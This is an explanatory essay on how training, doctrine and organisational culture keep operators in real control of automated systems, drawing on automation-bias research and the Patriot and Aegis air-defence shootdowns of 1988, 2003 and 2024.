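# How Training, Doctrine and Organisational Culture Keep People in Control of Automated Systems

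## What it takes for a person to control an automated system

Automation is the use of mechanical or electronic devices to observe, process information, decide or supply effort in a person's place. Airlines, hospitals, power stations and armed forces all depend on it, and most of them give a person, the operator, authority over what the machine does. The operator may be a pilot, a doctor, a radar technician or a commander who approves a strike. Operators can have this authority without being able to use it. Two organisations can buy almost the same system and leave their operators with very different amounts of real control, partly because they differ in how they train people, what written guidance they provide and which habits they reward.

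### One minute at an air-defence console

An air-defence crew may be late in a quiet shift when its radar detects an object. The software classifies the object, and a symbol on the screen marks its track (its plotted path) as hostile. If the object is a missile, it will arrive in about a minute. If it is an airliner, or a friendly aircraft whose identification signal has failed, firing will kill people the crew is there to protect.

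How much control a crew has depends first on how the work is divided between people and machine. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), an engineering psychologist's account of more than 35 years with the US Army's Patriot air-defence missile system, describes a continuum of control. Under manual control, people do most or all of the task themselves. Under in-the-loop control, the machine does much of the work, but people keep some key functions and make all or most of the decisions. In air defence, this usually means that a person authorises each shot. Under supervisory control, the system runs by itself while a person sets goals, watches and can intervene. Hawley reserves the term "autonomy" for systems in which nobody can intervene.

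Patriot offers both of the middle arrangements, and its engagement mode determines which one applies. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. An attentive crew might reach the same result in either mode, but the difference matters if the crew freezes. The system will then fire in automatic mode but not in semi-automatic mode, where holding fire is fortunate if the track is an airliner and disastrous if it is a missile.

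### Five things the operator has to do

Whatever the mode, the crew has a minute to do five things. Hawley divides Patriot's decision cycle into four stages (observe, orient, decide, act) and includes doubting and checking in the first two. This section separates doubting and checking for convenience, because they fail in different ways.

1. Notice that something needs a person's attention: a new track, a threat that the software has failed to mark, or a setting that will let the system fire by itself.
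2. Doubt the label enough to treat it as a claim that could be false.
3. Check it against evidence from somewhere else, such as flight schedules, the track's speed and height, or another unit's radar.
4. Decide by weighing what the check turned up, with going against the system as a live option.
5. Act in time, whether that means firing, holding fire or aborting a missile already in flight.

Independent judgment consists of doubting, checking and deciding. An operator exercises it when they reach a decision by weighing evidence beyond the system's output and could have decided differently.

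If any step fails, the operator remains formally in charge but has no real control. A crew that notices the track but never doubts its label will approve it, and in the log that approval looks just like a considered decision. If the crew doubts the label but has no second source, it can only guess. If it takes seventy seconds to establish that the track is an airliner, the answer comes too late to matter.

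US policy requires "positive human control" over such weapons, but Hawley says nobody has ever clearly defined the term. He has watched developers and commanders declare the requirement met by little more than a "warm body" at the control station, and he concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect a fully automated one. This is a practitioner's judgment, but experiments in other fields have measured how easily people stop exercising control they still hold.

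### Relying too much, and too little

Automation bias means relying on a system's output more than its accuracy warrants. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the operator fails to notice a problem because the system did not flag it, such as an incoming missile that the software never marks. In an error of commission, the operator follows wrong advice, for example by treating an airliner as hostile because the software marked it that way. In that case the operator did not doubt the advice, and so usually did not check it either.

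Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) produced both errors in an experiment, reported in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. They asked 120 students in the last two years of Australian medical degrees to prescribe drugs for nine written patient cases, each containing one serious prescribing error. In some cases the software warned of the error, in others it gave no help, and in the rest it failed to flag the error and raised a false alert about a safe drug. The students missed the error in 49.1% of the cases without help and 77.8% of those with faulty software. They left out the safe drug in 64.3% of the cases with false alerts, compared with 7.4% of those without help.

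The students could open a standard drug reference on the same system, and the researchers had told them that the alerts were sometimes incorrect and that they should always double-check. This warning alone did not get people to check the alerts. The study leaves open how much better practised professionals would do, since the participants were students working on a simulation and few had any training in electronic prescribing. The software did help when its alerts were correct, reducing misses to 8.3%. Lyell and colleagues also point to earlier studies in which some people looked at all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice, so looking up the right information does not guarantee that people will use it to check the advice.

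The evidence that time pressure worsens these problems is mixed. Some earlier studies found that it made people rely more on automation, while others found that it made them rely less. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate in view. Half the images came with a time limit. In about 7% of cases, wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgment. The time limit did not make such reversals more frequent, but it made the experts rely more on the AI and made the resulting errors larger. Experience helped somewhat, as the more experienced pathologists relied less on the advice.

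Better software does not eliminate automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a study of military cadets, cites a review by Lyell and Coiera reporting that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Operators of a system that is nearly always right have few chances to learn what its mistakes look like.

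The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, in which an operator rejects a system's advice when it should be followed. The operator is willing to doubt the system but makes the wrong decision about when to overrule it. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, replaced that identification with their own incorrect one. Telling the crew to distrust the system would not have helped them.

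An operator instead needs calibrated trust, so that reliance rises and falls with the system's accuracy in the situation at hand. *Trust in automation*, a research review by Lee and See, distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. An operator may trust a system but not use it because there is too little time or engaging it takes too much effort. Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the system can do, and use "resolution" for how finely trust follows changes in that capability. Suppose the air-defence software classifies well in an empty sky and badly in a crowded one. A crew with poor resolution trusts it about equally in both, so their trust may be right on average but too high when the sky is crowded. Researchers use Parasuraman and Riley's terms "misuse" for relying too much on automation and "disuse" for rejecting automation that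 would have helped.

Much of this work predates current AI, but the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the newer evidence and finds that automation bias persists with AI tools, including in medical diagnosis. In one randomised experiment it describes, 2,784 people labelled data with AI assistance. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, and also when they already thought well of AI. The first result suggests that people skip checks partly because of the effort involved. Labelling data is very different from air defence, though, and Bengio and colleagues note that the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are accountable for the result. An error rate measured on a prescribing screen therefore can't be applied to a missile battery.

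### Why automation leaves people the hardest part

Operators can also lose the ability to do a task by hand once a machine has taken it over. This skill decay makes them worse at checking and deciding as well as acting, because all three depend on knowing how the process behaves.

Bainbridge (1983) gives the classic explanation in *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper about industrial process control with some examples from the flight deck. A designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates as many tasks as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that nobody chose with a person in mind. These tasks amount to watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

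Taking over from an automated system requires manual skills, which fade without use, especially fine timing. An experienced operator who has spent a long period monitoring may therefore have become an inexperienced one. Operators have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the process needs unusual handling, so they need more skill than normal when they have less. They also need knowledge, which people build up by acting and seeing the result, and can recall easily only if they use it often. People retain little of what they are taught in a classroom unless they also practise it.

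A person also needs a current picture of what the system is doing. Bainbridge reports that operators who ran plants by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A person who has to take over at once works from minimum information. Air-defence crews are in this position. Hawley recounts that after Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft in 2003, the general who asked what had gone wrong described the crews' situation as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

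Monitoring an automated system is no easier than taking over from it. People cannot watch effectively for rare events for very long. Bainbridge calls monitoring "an impossible task" for a deeper, logical reason. An organisation installs a computer because it decides faster than a person can, using more variables and more exact criteria. The person therefore cannot verify its decisions as they happen, and can only judge whether they look acceptable. If human judgment was not good enough to make those decisions, it is hard to see on what basis it should overrule them.

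She concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, although automation is usually expected to reduce it. Operators get daily practice in thinking about the process when alarms are frequent, but none when the plant almost never needs them. She suggests that they control the plant by hand for part of every shift, or practise on a simulator where that is impossible. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so the training has to teach general strategies. She finds it ironic to drill operators in following instructions and then rely on them to provide the intelligence.

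Bainbridge supported her argument with fairly little data, and she was thinking more of chemical plants than of weapons. Later research supports parts of it. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours unaided had dropped by 6% three months after AI support was introduced. Strauch's 2017 tribute, also titled *Ironies of Automation*, describes an experiment in which operators who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than operators who monitored an automated one. Strauch, who had retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, reviewed more than three decades of research and accidents and judged that the problems Bainbridge described were still unresolved. Bainbridge did not think that preparing people better could solve them all. Where a failure develops within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers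 could not supply one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the process should not be built.

### Training, doctrine and culture, as distinct from design

That last point concerns design, which covers the displays, alarms and algorithms that the builders put into a system and the time they leave a person to respond. An organisation that has already bought its system relies mainly on training, doctrine and culture. Training is the instruction and practice that prepare people to use the system. Doctrine is the organisation's standing written guidance on how to use it, who may do so and in which mode. Organisational culture is the shared habits and expectations about what people may question, what they report and what earns them credit or blame. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) similarly sorts the causes of automation bias into the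 user, the technical design and the organisation, and observes that organisations can use the same technology in very different ways.

Training can in principle improve all five steps, since people can practise noticing and doubting as well as pressing buttons. In *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (2023), Christianson, Cooke and Herdt, two serving US officers and a researcher, want training to cover the machine's limits and the operators' own habits, particularly the tendency to take more risks with technology that feels safe. The prescribing experiment is a reason to be cautious about how much of this a briefing can achieve. Doctrine helps most with checking, deciding and acting in time, because it can require a second source before anyone fires, name the person who authorises the shot and set the mode, but it cannot make anyone suspicious of a label. Culture mainly affects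 whether people have doubts and voice them, since a junior operator who expects a reprimand for holding fire has good reason not to look closely for problems.

Design limits what training, doctrine and culture can do. A crew cannot check a track against data it cannot see, or intervene where the software does not allow it. Hawley's main complaint about Patriot's automatic mode is that it gives crews few points at which to intervene. Design changes made alone also have limits. In December 2023 the carmaker Tesla recalled two million vehicles to make its driver-assistance warnings more prominent and to suspend the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The update came with written notes that drivers could ignore, and with no training or test. When Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita described the case, the update's effect was still unclear and the US road-safety regulator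 had opened a new investigation.

Engineers build the switch that selects the engagement mode, but doctrine determines how it is set on a given day. A crew that forgets the setting can fire without meaning to.

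## How doctrine decides who acts first: the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems

Before a crew operates an air-defence system, the armed force sets written rules, which include the engagement mode, what the crew may shoot at, how sure it must be and whose permission it needs. The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis work in much the same way, but the two services have set different rules for them. Both services have also shot down aircraft by mistake.

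### Who may fire, and at what

Rules of engagement set out when a unit may use force. They usually include self-defence criteria, which let a unit fire without permission at something attacking it. A weapons control status sets how sure the crew must be of a target's identity before firing. Under "weapons free", a crew may fire at anything it has not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at what it has identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a direct order. The same unidentified track may therefore be a legitimate target under one status and off limits under another. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita note that commanders develop such controls for a particular theatre of war, partly to prevent fratricide (mistaken attacks on their own or allied forces).

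Patriot batteries belong to the Army but work under the operational control of the Air Force. Hawley describes a chain in which an Air Force controlling authority grants permission to engage and a battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. On an Aegis ship, the person with the authority to grant permission is on board. Montgomery (2019), a serving Navy commander, explains in the Naval War College paper *Trust in the Machine* that the commanding officer may delegate some responsibilities, but that the Navy expects a human, specifically the commanding officer, to decide whether to fire.

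The software's label can change which of these rules applies. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's part in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The batteries were there to stop ballistic missiles and had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions. A battery crew was therefore not supposed to fire at an aircraft, but if the software mislabelled the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, the crew could fire on its own authority. Such an error could move the decision from the Air Force to a single crew with about a minute to decide.

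### The same modes under different names

Patriot and Aegis both grew out of work in the late 1960s. Montgomery recounts that defence officials looked into combining the Army and Navy programmes, but concluded that a fully common system was impractical. Both systems track aircraft and missiles by radar, classify them and guide interceptor missiles towards them. Both rely partly on identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio challenge that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. Kahn and colleagues set out their modes side by side:

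| What the software does | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the track and leaves the crew to identify it | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| Identifies the track from its speed, position and IFF reply | Automatic identification mode | IFF, Identification and Drop-Track doctrines |
| Picks out threats and leaves a person to fire | Semi-automatic engagement mode | Auto SM doctrine |
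| Fires at threats that meet set criteria unless a person stops it | Automatic engagement mode | Auto-Special doctrine |

In Aegis, "doctrine" has a special meaning. A doctrine statement is an if-then rule that operators load into the ship's computer. The rules use features such as a track's range, altitude, course, speed and IFF reply. Montgomery explains that crews write these statements before a deployment, using what they know about threats in the region, and should update them when the ship moves elsewhere. Aegis operators therefore help decide what the software will treat as a threat.

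They can also disable the launchers with a keyed Fire Inhibit Switch. Aegis can fire without anyone's approval, but Montgomery reports that the Navy deliberately uses both the doctrine statements and the switch to put a human decision before firing.

### How automatic fire became Patriot's default

When Patriot entered service in January 1984, the Army's guidance was not to use automatic mode. Some in the Army had wanted it to be the normal way of fighting, but studies that Hawley worked on found the software too "brittle" to use against aircraft, meaning it could not deal reliably with unusual or ambiguous situations. Engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. As the trade publication Breaking Defense points out, almost everything on Safeguard's radar would have been hostile, and letting a missile through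 could have killed millions. Patriot's crews monitored lower airspace with much more traffic.

From 1988 the Army upgraded Patriot to intercept short-range ballistic missiles as well, and in the 1991 Gulf War crews used it against Iraqi Scuds. These interceptions were too fast and complex for a person to control directly, so the crews switched to automatic mode. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no crew shot one down. Hawley says the Army left the war "very full of itself" about Patriot and came to rely on automatic mode more than was justified.

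Patriot's performance in the Gulf War was long disputed. Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues (1999), in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*, reviewed two official Army studies and a rival analysis by two scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The Army's confidence was therefore based partly on a record that outside experts contested.

In 1992 Hawley summarised the known hazards of automation in a working paper and urged the people developing Patriot and its training to be cautious with automatic mode, but did not persuade them. Kahn and colleagues report that the Army's Patriot manual of May 2002 made automatic engagement the default. The manual also included a warning that crews would have very little time to decide once the system had classified a target as a ballistic missile.

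Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army Research Laboratory report, describes how Patriot's operators gradually became supervisors as the Army added automation to cope with more sophisticated threats. Operational tests had shown that the software could misclassify tracks, but the Army did not include this in its tactics or standing procedures. By 2003, crews had a default suited to fast missiles and little written guidance on when to distrust it.

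### The loss of the Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when the Tornado began its descent. Its flight profile matched the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the crew saw the symbol for one coming directly towards them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide whether to engage. They fired, killing both men in the aircraft.

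US Central Command's investigators concluded that the Patriot crew had fired in perceived self-defence and had followed its procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board of inquiry found eight contributory factors, most of them in guidance, procedures and planning. For example, Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

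The IFF challenge was also a weaker check than it may have seemed. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery could challenge aircraft in an encrypted mode, but it had not loaded the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used, and the board concluded that this made the accident more likely. The software also used the lack of an IFF reply as one of the features that identified hostile missiles, so the evidence the crew found when it looked beyond the label on the screen was not independent of that label.

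The crew had difficulty getting other evidence because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery, and they could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The board thought that seeing it would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

The board judged that if the crew had delayed firing, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. To hold fire, the crew would have had to go against that training while an apparent missile approached their own position.

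### The order to bring the launchers to ready

After this loss, commanders apparently wanted someone to check each target before Patriot fired. Hawley writes that they had batteries leave their software in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so the system could not engage a track until someone returned a launcher to ready status. This added a human check while keeping the speed of automatic mode.

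It failed on 2 April, when electromagnetic interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion's command post wanted the batteries to prepare to engage and gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and only the standby setting was keeping them from firing. Once the launchers were ready, the first one available fired.

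The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type of Patriot missile that uses its own seeker as it nears the target. There was no ballistic missile to hit, and the seeker found a US Navy F-18 instead. The missile killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Hawley thinks the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reported that a military investigation had attributed the loss to operators, including those at two Patriot batteries. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director. But under the standby arrangement, the order "ready", which normally comes before "fire", gave the software permission to fire.

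Some crews did not trust their screens. Montgomery quotes Robert Riggs, a reporter embedded with a Patriot unit, who watched operators wonder whether the computer's targets were real. Some of the ballistic missiles it reported did not exist, and others were friendly aircraft. Crews with doubts did not always have anyone to ask. The Defense Science Board found that a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield, and that even its link to battalion headquarters was sometimes weak.

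### How many incidents, and in which mode

Published counts of these events differ. In April 2003 CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet* described the F-18 as the third known case in which Patriot had failed to distinguish friend from enemy, whereas Hawley's 2007 report records two fratricides. The Defense Science Board's summary lists three incidents, but Patriot units fired in only two of them, which explains the difference. In the third, a US pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and attacked it, but nobody was hurt. Montgomery identifies the aircraft as an F-16 and says that the battery's radar had locked on to it, so a journalist could reasonably have counted this as a Patriot error too.

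US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The two shootdowns killed three airmen.

It is less clear which engagement mode Patriot was in during each incident. Breaking Defense reports that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode when the Tornado was lost, and that the Army then took them off automatic fire. Kahn and colleagues say that in some of the incidents Patriot was only in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. The Ministry of Defence describes the crew launching the missile but does not name the mode. The Defense Science Board describes Patriot's operating protocol in the war as "largely automatic".

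These accounts fit together if the setting depended on the type of threat. Hawley says the batteries in the F-18 case were in "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode". A battery in this mode could have fired by itself at anything it classified as a ballistic missile, such as the false track, but waited for a person to approve firing at anything it classified as an anti-radiation missile, such as the Tornado. This is the most plausible reading of the sources, but none of them confirms it for the Tornado battery.

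If this account is right, the two losses had different causes. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made the decision it was supposed to make, but had little to base it on besides the software's classification. In the F-18 case, people set off an engagement without realising that they had made the decision. Putting every battery in semi-automatic mode might have prevented the F-18 loss, but it would not have prevented the loss of the Tornado.

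### A default for a different war

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's operating philosophy a poor match for the conditions in Iraq. Heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic protocol, but in 30 days the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board put the ratio at 4,000 friendly flights to each enemy missile.

A made-up error rate shows why the ratio of friendly aircraft to missiles matters. Suppose the software had caught every ballistic missile and mislabelled one friendly sortie in 4,000. Over the whole war it would have raised nine correct alarms and about ten false ones, so a crew that fired at every alarm would have been wrong more often than right. In an attack by hundreds of missiles, with few friendly aircraft in the air, the same software's alarms would almost always have been right. A commander choosing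 the default mode therefore needs to know what is likely to be in the sky as well as how accurate the software is.

The board also noted that the 60 deployed Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare failure was likely to happen eventually. It found that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The Army had set Patriot up to fire quickly while relying on a safeguard it had reason to doubt.

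### What it cost to take away the authority to fire

After the F-18 loss, the Air Force withdrew Patriot units' authority to engage, even in self-defence. Units could fire only when the Air Force controlling authority specifically approved the shot. This dealt with the problem that the Tornado case had exposed, since a crew could no longer decide on its own to shoot down an aircraft that the software had labelled as a missile.

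It also left areas that Patriot was defending more exposed to ballistic missiles, which often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask permission and wait for an answer. Hawley says the decision in effect took Patriot "out of the fight". Until then, the batteries had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas they were assigned to defend. The Defense Science Board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable one, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. There were no more ballistic missiles to engage after the restriction, so the coalition never found out what harm the restriction would have done. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

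The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more oversight and control of Patriot's major actions, which would require changes to software, displays and training. It also expected future wars to be harder, with operators facing aircraft and missiles at the same time. Hawley accepts that large missile attacks call for a high level of automation, and warns that operators who control the system too closely during one could be overwhelmed. Requiring approval for every shot may protect friendly aircraft but leave the people Patriot is defending more exposed to missiles.

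### The Navy's approach and the *Vincennes*

Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army's doctrine and training, together with Patriot's apparent success in 1991, biased its crews towards the machine, while the Navy biased Aegis crews towards human decisions. As part of their evidence, they note that several qualified sailors, both officers and enlisted, take part in identifying a track and can do the work by hand even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode. They also quote a 1991 Navy training manual that warns crews about faulty IFF equipment and stresses how much responsibility the people on watch carry.

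Montgomery describes a similar culture from inside the Navy and attributes it partly to the tradition of holding the commanding officer responsible for everything the ship does. She also found that operators lacked confidence in Aegis, partly because they did not understand how the doctrine statements interacted and partly because any radar can miss real contacts or show false ones. On this account, the Navy prefers human decisions partly because operators do not understand the system well enough to calibrate their trust in it.

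The cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 even though its doctrine had people act first. On 3 July 1988 the ship was fighting Iranian speedboats in the Persian Gulf when the flight took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's military also used. The airliner climbed steadily along a commercial air corridor and transmitted a civilian IFF code. Aegis recorded both facts correctly, but the ship's combat information team associated a military IFF code with the aircraft and reported that it was descending. The ship called the aircraft on distress channels and got no reply. The team classified it as an Iranian F-14 fighter, and the captain ordered the crew to fire, killing all 290 people aboard.

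The captain decided to engage about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first learned of the possible threat. He had longer than the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, but he was also directing the battle with the speedboats. Admiral William Fogarty, who investigated the shootdown, found that this left the captain very little time to check what his team told him, and noted that the captain had great confidence in them. An Iraqi jet had hit another US ship, the USS *Stark*, the year before, and Fogarty listed the memory of that attack among the pressures on the captain.

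Montgomery argues that relying on the machine might have saved the airliner. But according to Kahn and colleagues, the crew did not seem to recognise the system's data at all, which is different from considering the data and rejecting them. They add that later Navy research also pointed to the design of the Aegis displays and to confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes. Distrust of automation may have contributed, but so may the confusing display and the crew's expectation of an attack.

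David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate USS *Sides*, correctly decided that the aircraft was not a threat. His ship was 18 nautical miles from the *Vincennes* and had a less advanced radar. He later said in a BBC documentary that the aircraft met none of the threat criteria. He also recalled daily worst-case intelligence warnings that could make an officer paranoid if he forgot how much ordinary traffic passed through the Gulf. The *Sides* was not in a gun battle, so the two captains were deciding under different conditions. Still, people reached both the right conclusion and the wrong one that day, which makes it hard to blame the disaster solely on the Navy's preference for human decisions.

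### How far the comparison holds

The two services differed in much more than doctrine. Patriot batteries in 2003 were defending fixed areas in wartime against a known and narrow threat, mostly ballistic missiles that arrived very quickly. Aegis ships face threats from every direction, often in peacetime, when firing by mistake could start a conflict. Montgomery gives these differences as reasons for the contrasting doctrines. She also describes Patriot's operators as junior and inexperienced, whereas a warship's captain is on board and answerable for every shot. Any of these differences could affect how crews behave, so comparing the two services cannot isolate the effect of doctrine.

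The written evidence for the Navy's attitude is also weak. The 1991 manual was written three years after the *Vincennes* shootdown, so it cannot show what that crew had learned, and it predates Patriot's losses by 12 years. It warns that IFF equipment may not be working, and advises crews to get as many air units as possible onto an unidentified contact. But if time is short and no correct reply arrives, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". Although the manual allows for faulty equipment, this is the same presumption that was behind the Tornado's loss, and a Navy crew that followed it with a minute to decide might well have fired too.

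Shootdowns alone also do not show which approach is safer. Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements in 2003, but the published comparisons give no equivalent figure for Aegis and no count of the times either kind of crew rightly held fire. On 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes a US Central Command statement that both aviators ejected safely. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes crews under stress from an unexpectedly early volley of Houthi drones and missiles, and attributes the shootdown and a near miss to many problems, some of them systemic. A Navy crew can evidently make the kind of mistake that Patriot crews made in 2003, but the outcome alone does not show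 whether the crew trusted the system too much or too little.

Patriot's own history is a better guide to what doctrine can do, because the Army went from discouraging automatic mode in 1984 to making it the default by 2002. The comparison is imperfect, since the Army had also upgraded the system and given it the job of stopping ballistic missiles. The F-18 case comes closest to isolating the effect of a prescribed operating mode. The false track and the tactical director's order could have been the same with the batteries in semi-automatic mode, but someone would still have had to authorise the shot.

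## Practising with automation that makes mistakes

In every engagement mode, crews have to learn through practice when to doubt a label. Rote drills teach the opposite, because they reward trainees for carrying out a fixed procedure quickly and correctly. Hawley wants crews to work through "tough cases" instead, which are hands-on problems that stretch their skill and deepen their understanding of the system, so that they learn when to trust it and when to look more closely.

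### What Patriot crews practised before 2003

The Army's board of inquiry into the 2003 shootdowns called Patriot "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard", and criticised the training for emphasising rote drills over judgment. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) explains that the Army taught crews to fight an air battle in much the same way as it taught them to set up their equipment. Setup follows known steps in a fixed order, so an instructor can time each step and count the mistakes. But an air battle has no fixed order, and the operator has to work out what matters from what is on the screen. A trainee could meet the standard for every separate task and still have little idea how to fight the battle as a whole.

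These drills train the last of the operator's five steps, acting in time, but give little practice in doubting or checking. Hawley says success in them still became, in practice, the test of whether a crew was ready for duty. He thinks crews trained this way become brittle in the same sense as Patriot's software.

Crews also had little time to learn. After the 1991 war the Army reduced operator training and the experience level of its crews. Hawley and colleagues asked people who knew the system how long it took to qualify. A new officer could become a tactical control officer, who normally makes the firing decisions in a battery, after about eight months. An enlisted soldier could become that officer's assistant after about nine, and more than half of the initial course was about maintenance. Israel's Patriot force required at least 31 months of training and unit experience for the officer's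 post, and it automatically took operators off alert duty if they failed a periodic examination. US air traffic controllers needed 28 to 40 months before they could direct traffic alone.

These figures show that the Army trained its operators for much less time, but not that longer courses would have saved either aircraft. Hawley and colleagues do not claim that Israel or the air traffic service had found the right length, and more months of rote drill might only have made crews faster at the drills. They put more weight on how people practise than on how long. Units often let crews play through simulated battles without close supervision. In deliberate practice, by contrast, an expert watches the trainees, explains why each decision was good or bad, and has them repeat the parts that went wrong.

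### Writing a tough case

Hawley and colleagues describe how to build such practice. Trainers list the skills the job requires, write scenario events that call for those skills, and decide in advance what counts as acceptable performance. If they want a crew to practise doubting the software, the scenario has to give the crew a reason to doubt it. For example, an instructor might have a friendly jet descend towards the battery without answering the identification challenge. The software would label the jet a missile, but a neighbouring unit's radar would show that it was an aircraft. The instructor would then check whether the crew asked the neighbouring unit as well as whether it fired, since a crew can hold fire for a bad reason.

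The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot crews to train on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Hawley and colleagues, who quote the Board, agree but warn that adding copies of the 2003 events isn't enough. Once an abnormal event has been in the syllabus for a while, crews learn it as one more routine. The 2003 errors were also examples of a larger class, so the next error may look different.

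Trainees need to understand why the software goes wrong. A crew that knows that the software identifies anti-radiation missiles partly by their flight profile can work out that a descending jet might fit the same profile, even if the crew has never seen this happen. Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman argued in 1997 that operators should learn to recognise the situations in which a system's advice is suspect, and to trust it more in other situations. This is a form of critical thinking in which the operator asks what would have to be true for the system's label to be right, and looks for signs that the label is wrong. Hawley and colleagues support the idea but are unsure whether even well-prepared operators could do this reliably.

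Practising for mistakes may be harder still with a system that learned from data instead of following written rules. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, who warns that real battlefields always vary more than the data used to build and check such systems. Instructors may not be able to explain why the system makes a particular mistake, but they can teach operators which conditions its data lacked.

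Operators' knowledge of a system's weaknesses can also go out of date. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, found that a new version of Patriot's software performed better than its predecessor against some threats and worse against others. Years of experience with the old version would have given a crew good reason to trust the new one in some situations where it had become less reliable.

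### How much doubt a label deserves

Operators also need to know how likely a given label is to be wrong, which depends on the mix of missiles and aircraft in the sky. Suppose that each of the same 41,000 sorties from 2003 appears as one track, alongside the nine missile attacks, and that the software recognises every missile but misreads one aircraft in 500 as a missile. This error rate is invented and is eight times the rate in the earlier example.

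The software would then raise 82 false alarms (41,000 ÷ 500) and nine correct ones. The chance that a missile label is right would be about 10% (9 ÷ 91).

The same software would have classified 99.8% of all tracks correctly. If an instructor gave trainees that figure, they would probably trust the software's missile labels far too much. Nearly all of its correct answers would be aircraft labelled as aircraft, so the figure would be little help to a crew deciding what to do when a missile symbol appears.

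The answer is different in a saturation attack, when an enemy fires many missiles at once to overwhelm the defence. Suppose 200 missiles arrive while 500 friendly aircraft are flying. The software makes the same kind of error at the same rate, but now 200 of its 201 alarms are real.

A check helps more in one case than in the other. Suppose the crew can consult a second source, such as another unit's radar, which agrees with the missile label for 95% of real missiles and 10% of misread aircraft (these figures are also invented).

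| | Iraq, 2003 | Saturation attack |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles | 9 | 200 |
| Friendly aircraft tracks | 41,000 | 500 |
| Aircraft mislabelled as missiles | 82 | 1 |
| Chance that a missile label is right | 10% | 99.5% |
| The same, if the second source agrees | 51% | over 99.9% |
| The same, if the second source disagrees | under 1% | 92% |

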